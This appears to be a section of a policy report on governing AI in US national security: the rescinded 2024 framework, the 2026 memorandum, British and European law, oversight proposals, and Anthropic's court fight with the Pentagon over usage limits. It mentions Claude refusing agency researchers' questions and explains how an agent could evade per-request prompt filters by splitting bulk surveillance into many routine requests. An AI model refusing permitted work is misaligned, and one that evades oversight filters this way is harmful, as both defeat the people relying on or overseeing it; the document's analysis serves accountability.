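The most detailed American rules on AI in security work lasted about 19 months. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued under President Biden, barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. It also barred them from removing people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies that used AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike had to test it rigorously and have trained staff oversee the estimates. They also had to warn readers when they distributed analysis based solely on AI, a rule that would have applied to the CIA's first AI report if the boldest accounts of it are right.

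Other uses counted as high-impact, including classifying someone as a security threat in ways that could affect their liberty. For these, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. Where feasible, someone not directly involved in developing the system had to evaluate it. The agency also had to train operators, take steps against automation bias, list its high-impact systems every year and protect staff who reported misuse.

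The program that scored the clerk for detention would have counted as high-impact, because the definition covered AI whose output was "a principal basis for a decision or action". The definition might not have covered the program that discarded texts, since no one saw those texts and so no one made a decision about them.

The framework had other gaps. A ban on decisions made "solely" by AI does little if an officer can satisfy it by taking a minute to sign a list. The annual inventory went to the president's national security adviser, not to Congress. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the minimum practices for up to a year at a time, for example when compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Departments had to publish the number of waivers, but not the reasons for them. No one could enforce the framework in court, and the next president could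 cancel it.

### What the 2026 memorandum changed

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also rescinds "associated guidance", which appears to include the framework.

| Safeguard in 2024 | In the June 2026 memorandum |
| --- | --- |
| Bans on tracking people for exercising their rights and on suppressing speech | Kept in general terms, as a ban on censorship and on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
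| Human accountability | Kept, and placed on commanders and agency heads |
| Testing | Kept, with the Pentagon, NSA and Director of National Intelligence writing the methods |
| Operator training | Kept, through a new curriculum |
| Lists of prohibited and high-impact uses | No equivalent |
| Evaluation by someone outside the development team | No equivalent |
| Yearly inventory and published waiver counts | No equivalent, though a later policy must include reporting requirements |
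| Protection for staff who report misuse of AI | No equivalent |

It also requires that no company be able to disable or significantly change a system that American forces rely on without the government's approval.

Some of the missing rules may return. The memorandum ordered a policy on AI use within 90 days, by 3 September, and said the policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which include testing and inventories. No public version seems to have appeared. A classified annex was due by the same date and could contain limits that the public can't see. The White House budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems are responsible for writing the policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out that committee's structure and the NSA director's role as national manager of these systems, so the NSA,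 which uses AI heavily, will probably help to write its own rules.

Opinions of the memorandum depend partly on what it is compared with, so opposing views can both be right. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) compares it with the 2024 framework and finds almost no practical instructions for protecting rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares it with Trump's earlier orders, which had mostly removed restrictions, and sees growing caution. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when the law protects permanent residents too. A memorandum can't repeal the law, but an agency could follow the memorandum's wording when deciding whose privacy to protect.

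The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses Biden's memorandum of having "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". A more practical objection to the old rules is that when paperwork delays a good translation tool, recordings go unheard, as the FBI's backlog showed, and officers may have worse software at work than at home. Waivers were meant for such cases, but applying for one also takes time.

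In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, view the memorandum more favorably than EPIC does. Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft experiments, finds more continuity than change. He approves of making commanders answerable for AI, but says this works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum leaves open who decides which uses are lawful. He thinks Congress should write the limits into law and fund independent evaluation. That seems right, because commanders can't be the only check on their own orders.

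### Britain and Europe

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister approves most warrants for intrusive surveillance and a judicial commissioner reviews the decision. The commissioner's office also audits the agencies, and a tribunal hears complaints. For communications collected in bulk, the main safeguards apply when an analyst selects something to examine, so they seem to leave software about as much freedom as the American query rules do. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the controls on large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted to train software on them.

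*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International, argues that the Act leaves serious gaps and that the agencies can be exempt from many other safeguards. For example, British data protection law generally forbids the intelligence services to make significant decisions about people solely by automated means, but they can set this rule aside for national security. The group wants clear prohibitions, especially on automated decisions. It admits relying on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries, so its legal criticism is stronger than its account of what British agencies do.

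The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply if the police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement. So in an EU country, the Act could cover the police program that put the clerk on a detention list but not the program it relied on, which discarded his texts. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence. Countries also don't have to apply its rules when protecting national security, although they must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions.

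In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception violated the right to privacy. The court held that this right applies at every stage, including when software searches messages that no analyst has opened, and that the intrusion grows as the process gets closer to a person reading them. It also required independent authorisation at the start and independent review afterwards. Europeans therefore have a better basis than Americans for challenging automated processing that happens before anyone reads the messages, but they first have to find out that it happened.

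### Four ways to restore oversight

An inventory of AI systems would take the least effort of any proposal. At two days' work per entry, listing the CIA's 300 or so AI projects would take three people about a year. Agencies object that a complete list would help foreign spies, which is a good reason to keep the full version classified and publish only the number of systems of each kind. A list of names wouldn't help an overseer much, so each entry should give the system's purpose, its threshold, its measured error rate and what happens to the material it rejects.

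Audit access costs more because auditors who understand both surveillance law and machine learning are scarce and can earn more elsewhere. Reading 300 decisions a week at 20 minutes each would occupy two or three of them for a single system. Leakers and foreign hackers would also want a detailed log of everything an agency does, so auditors should probably read it on the agency's premises. The privacy board's staff were concerned that close scrutiny makes officers reluctant to carry out proper searches. *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) proposes widening the coverage of the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal records about individuals, and adding independent oversight. Any new watchdog would need better protection than the privacy board had, and the courts may not allow Congress to provide it.

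The main drawback of independent testing is delay. Suppliers may update a model every few weeks, so a full evaluation could be out of date before anyone reads it. To reduce this problem, testers could keep a secret set of old cases, including ones like the clerk's, and rerun it after each update. They would save the full evaluation for new uses. They would also test officers together with the software, since a system that performs well alone may still lead tired reviewers into mistakes. Commanders will want an exception for emergencies, which is reasonable if it expires and somebody outside the command learns that they used it.

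Reporting to legislatures takes up members' time and requires staff with security clearances and technical knowledge. Agencies fear leaks, but legislators can also learn about an abuse and be unable to act on it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records but could not lawfully contradict him in public, and most Americans learned the truth from Snowden three months later.

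Deadlines for publishing unclassified summaries would help, but agencies can miss them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Republican chair of the Senate intelligence committee and its senior Democrat asked the government in spring 2026 to publish the surveillance court's March ruling within 15 days. Their request was unsuccessful. Congress could enforce such deadlines by stopping funding for a system if the report on it doesn't arrive. Because an agency might then lose a useful tool over late paperwork, legislators would probably grant extensions.

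## Can the company that supplies the model limit its use?

In early 2026, while American oversight bodies were losing staff and independence, Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers, refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by banning the company from its supply chain under two laws. A federal judge in California struck down one ban in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

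A supplier can still refuse to sell. But once it has delivered a model to a classified network, it can't see what officials ask the model to do, so any limit depends mainly on whether the customer keeps its word.

### How a contract dispute became a ban

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for defence users allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

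In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. ASIS International's *Legal Report* gives the deadline as 180 days.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that the company was both unsafe for the military to use and essential to it.

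Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

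### Why the word "lawful" mattered

A promise to use a model only for lawful purposes restricts an agency only as much as the law does. Suppose an agency buys a year of location and web-browsing records for 100,000 people in Ohio, which it can generally do without a warrant. If an analyst needs two hours to work out where one person worships and whom they visit at night, profiling everyone would take 100 analysts a full year. A model might finish in a weekend. The agency would then have put the equivalent of a small city under surveillance, even though the purchase and each profile could be legal.

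The Pentagon's reported request to analyse bulk commercial data was for this kind of work. *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026), a post by Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against mass surveillance, quotes press reports that Anthropic was nevertheless willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

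Restore the Fourth objects that this material includes many Americans' messages, collected incidentally. Anthropic's distinction makes some sense, because a court approves the procedures for Section 702 collection, while no judge reviews a purchase from a data broker. But the objection shows a weakness in the term "mass surveillance". An agency can say that its work is not "mass" because it chooses targets one at a time, or not "domestic" because the targets are abroad.

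A requirement that use be lawful is an even weaker limit on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban them, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. Under a contract that allowed every lawful use, the customer could therefore loosen some of the limits on its own.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Anthropic delivers its model to the Pentagon or to a contractor and has no access to it after that. The California court found it undisputed that the company can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The company also can't add a small update unnoticed, because each new version is a complete replacement that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

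A supplier that wants to enforce a limit in these conditions has several options, none of them very good.

| Method | What it might prevent | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clause in the contract | Use by officials who respect the contract | The supplier can't see a breach |
| Training the model to refuse | Requests that are plainly forbidden | The model doesn't know what the agency will do with its answers |
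| A filter that blocks prompts | Requests that match a written rule | It may block legitimate work during an operation |
| Supplier staff with clearances who read the logs | Patterns across many requests | The agency has to let them in |
| Withholding the next model | Future use | The old model keeps working |

The government version of Claude includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. The company's limits on the Pentagon were therefore purely contractual.

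Even a filter that could block prompts might miss the surveillance in Ohio. An AI agent could send 100,000 separate requests, each asking for a summary of one person's records, and a filter that checked each request separately would treat them all as routine. Somebody would have to count the requests, which an inspector general could do but Anthropic couldn't, because the agency holds the log.

Filters also block some prompts by mistake. If a filter blocked one in 1,000 legitimate prompts, a command that sent 50,000 a day would get 50 refusals. A refusal would be a nuisance in an office, but it could lead to deaths during an air attack. The June 2026 presidential memorandum also appears to rule out a filter under the supplier's control.

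That leaves Anthropic with only the contract to limit how its model is used. If it learned of a breach, it could sue or stop supplying new models. But it would probably learn of one only if somebody inside a secret programme told it.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles that included "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force".

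This sounds close to what Anthropic had asked for, but the wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. If "domestic mass surveillance" means only surveillance that is already illegal, the prohibition does not protect the people in Ohio. And a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon could be responsible for everything it hits without having chosen the targets. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the arrangements "safety theater", though he was describing a rival that had just won the business his company had lost.

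Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also received Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Hegseth's order covers every contract for AI services, so their contracts should now contain the "any lawful use" clause too. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that no other vendor had raised the same concerns. By June, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic and was putting OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on classified networks.

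The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has proposed a similar clause for its AI contracts. Under such a rule, a company that insisted on limits would risk losing most of its federal business. Unless most capable suppliers refuse the same work, one company's refusal mostly changes which model the government uses.

### Two courts and one set of facts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the ban challenged there. The court was reluctant to manage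 how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The final rulings differ partly because the laws do.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
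| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The Pentagon's procedural errors | They mattered | They were harmless |
| Result | Ban struck down | Ban upheld, two votes to one |

By the time Judge Lin ruled, the government had dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic might have a back door into deployed models. It had also conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from doing any business with the company. Judge Lin decided that section 3252 is about covert sabotage and doesn't cover a supplier that openly refuses a contract term.

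The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation.

Both incidents look less serious in Judge Lin's account. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

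The appeals court also made a broader argument that doesn't depend on those incidents. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the way a company trains its model could be enough to constrain military operations, even if the company never touches the model again. That is technically correct, since a trained model can refuse a request without the supplier's involvement. But every major commercial model is trained to refuse some requests, so the court's reasoning gives the Pentagon wide discretion over which supplier to exclude.

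The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, and there is evidence for both views. Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that the contract term mattered most, because Anthropic could have avoided punishment by signing. The scale of the punishment fits Judge Lin's view better, because the Pentagon could have ended its own contract without attacking the company's "arrogance" or telling every contractor to cut ties with it.

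On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

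The government's appeal against Judge Lin's March order has been on hold while the Washington case proceeds. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports no further action in California since her permanent injunction, and advises contractors to treat the Washington ban as still in force. Anthropic's win in California therefore hasn't restored its place in the Pentagon's supply chain.

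### The Pentagon's case

Suppose drones approach a base, and officers want an AI agent to assign targets to the guns. Lawyers might reasonably disagree about whether that makes the guns fully autonomous. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of their limits. No commander would want to do that while drones were approaching.

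The democratic argument is at least as strong. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company allowed to veto autonomous weapons could later veto the defence of an ally. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

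Officials also worry that a model may have limits they don't know about. In July, Justice Department lawyers argued that an AI model is too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware, Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). Testers could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. This problem applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models.

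These arguments justify buying from another supplier, but they are a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic from other companies' contracts. The Pentagon answers that a contractor might build planning software on Claude, which would then bind the Pentagon to limits it had rejected. Judge Lin replied that this problem appeared nowhere in the memo justifying the ban, and that ordinary procurement rules seem to cover subcontractors.

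The two sides describe the limits differently. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record describes only the two disputed restrictions in the Pentagon's version of the terms. Michael may have meant the stricter commercial terms, or read "autonomous warfare" broadly.

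### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that it knew how its models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. GPT-5.2's choices changed from one simulated crisis to another, which supports some of this caution. A company that knows its product fails under certain conditions should say so, and may reasonably refuse to sell it to someone who plans to use it under those conditions.

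However, this argument no longer supports the limit on weapons if models become reliable enough. The Pentagon can also run its own tests, though it has cut the staff who would evaluate weapons containing the models.

Amodei's other argument was that existing law wasn't written for what AI can do with data on Americans. The Ohio example supports him, and better models would make the problem worse. But this is mainly an argument for changing the law. Until Congress acts, Anthropic can keep its own product out of such work, which is more than most people affected by the work can do. Its surveillance limit covered only Americans, so it would not have protected the clerk.

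### The case for a statute

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with the libertarian Cato Institute and others, supported Anthropic in the California case. But a group can defend a company's right to refuse without relying on that company to protect the public. The Cato Institute argues that Congress should set the rules on surveillance, autonomous weapons and the extent of lawful use. Judge Lin wrote in March that these questions were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation".

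A statute would protect people like the clerk's cousin better than a company policy would. The cousin isn't a party to Anthropic's contract, so she probably couldn't enforce it even if she discovered a breach. The agency could also give her records to Gemini instead. Anthropic could change its policy under pressure from investors, who have been able to buy its shares on Nasdaq since 19 November. A statute could bind every agency, whichever model it used, and give her a right to sue.

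Restore the Fourth wants the law to count a query each time an LLM processes an American's communications. Each query would require a record and, under the reforms the group supports, a warrant. This would apply the same rules to processing as to searching, but it might stop agencies from using an LLM to translate or sort intercepts at all, because software often has to process a message to determine whether it involves an American.

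A narrower law could require a court order before an agency uses purchased records to profile Americans in bulk. It would cover profiling the 100,000 people in Ohio but not translating foreign intercepts. Congress would have to set the number of people at which the rule applies, and an agency could try to stay below it by splitting the work among several offices. An inspector with access to all the offices' logs could detect this by adding up the profiles.
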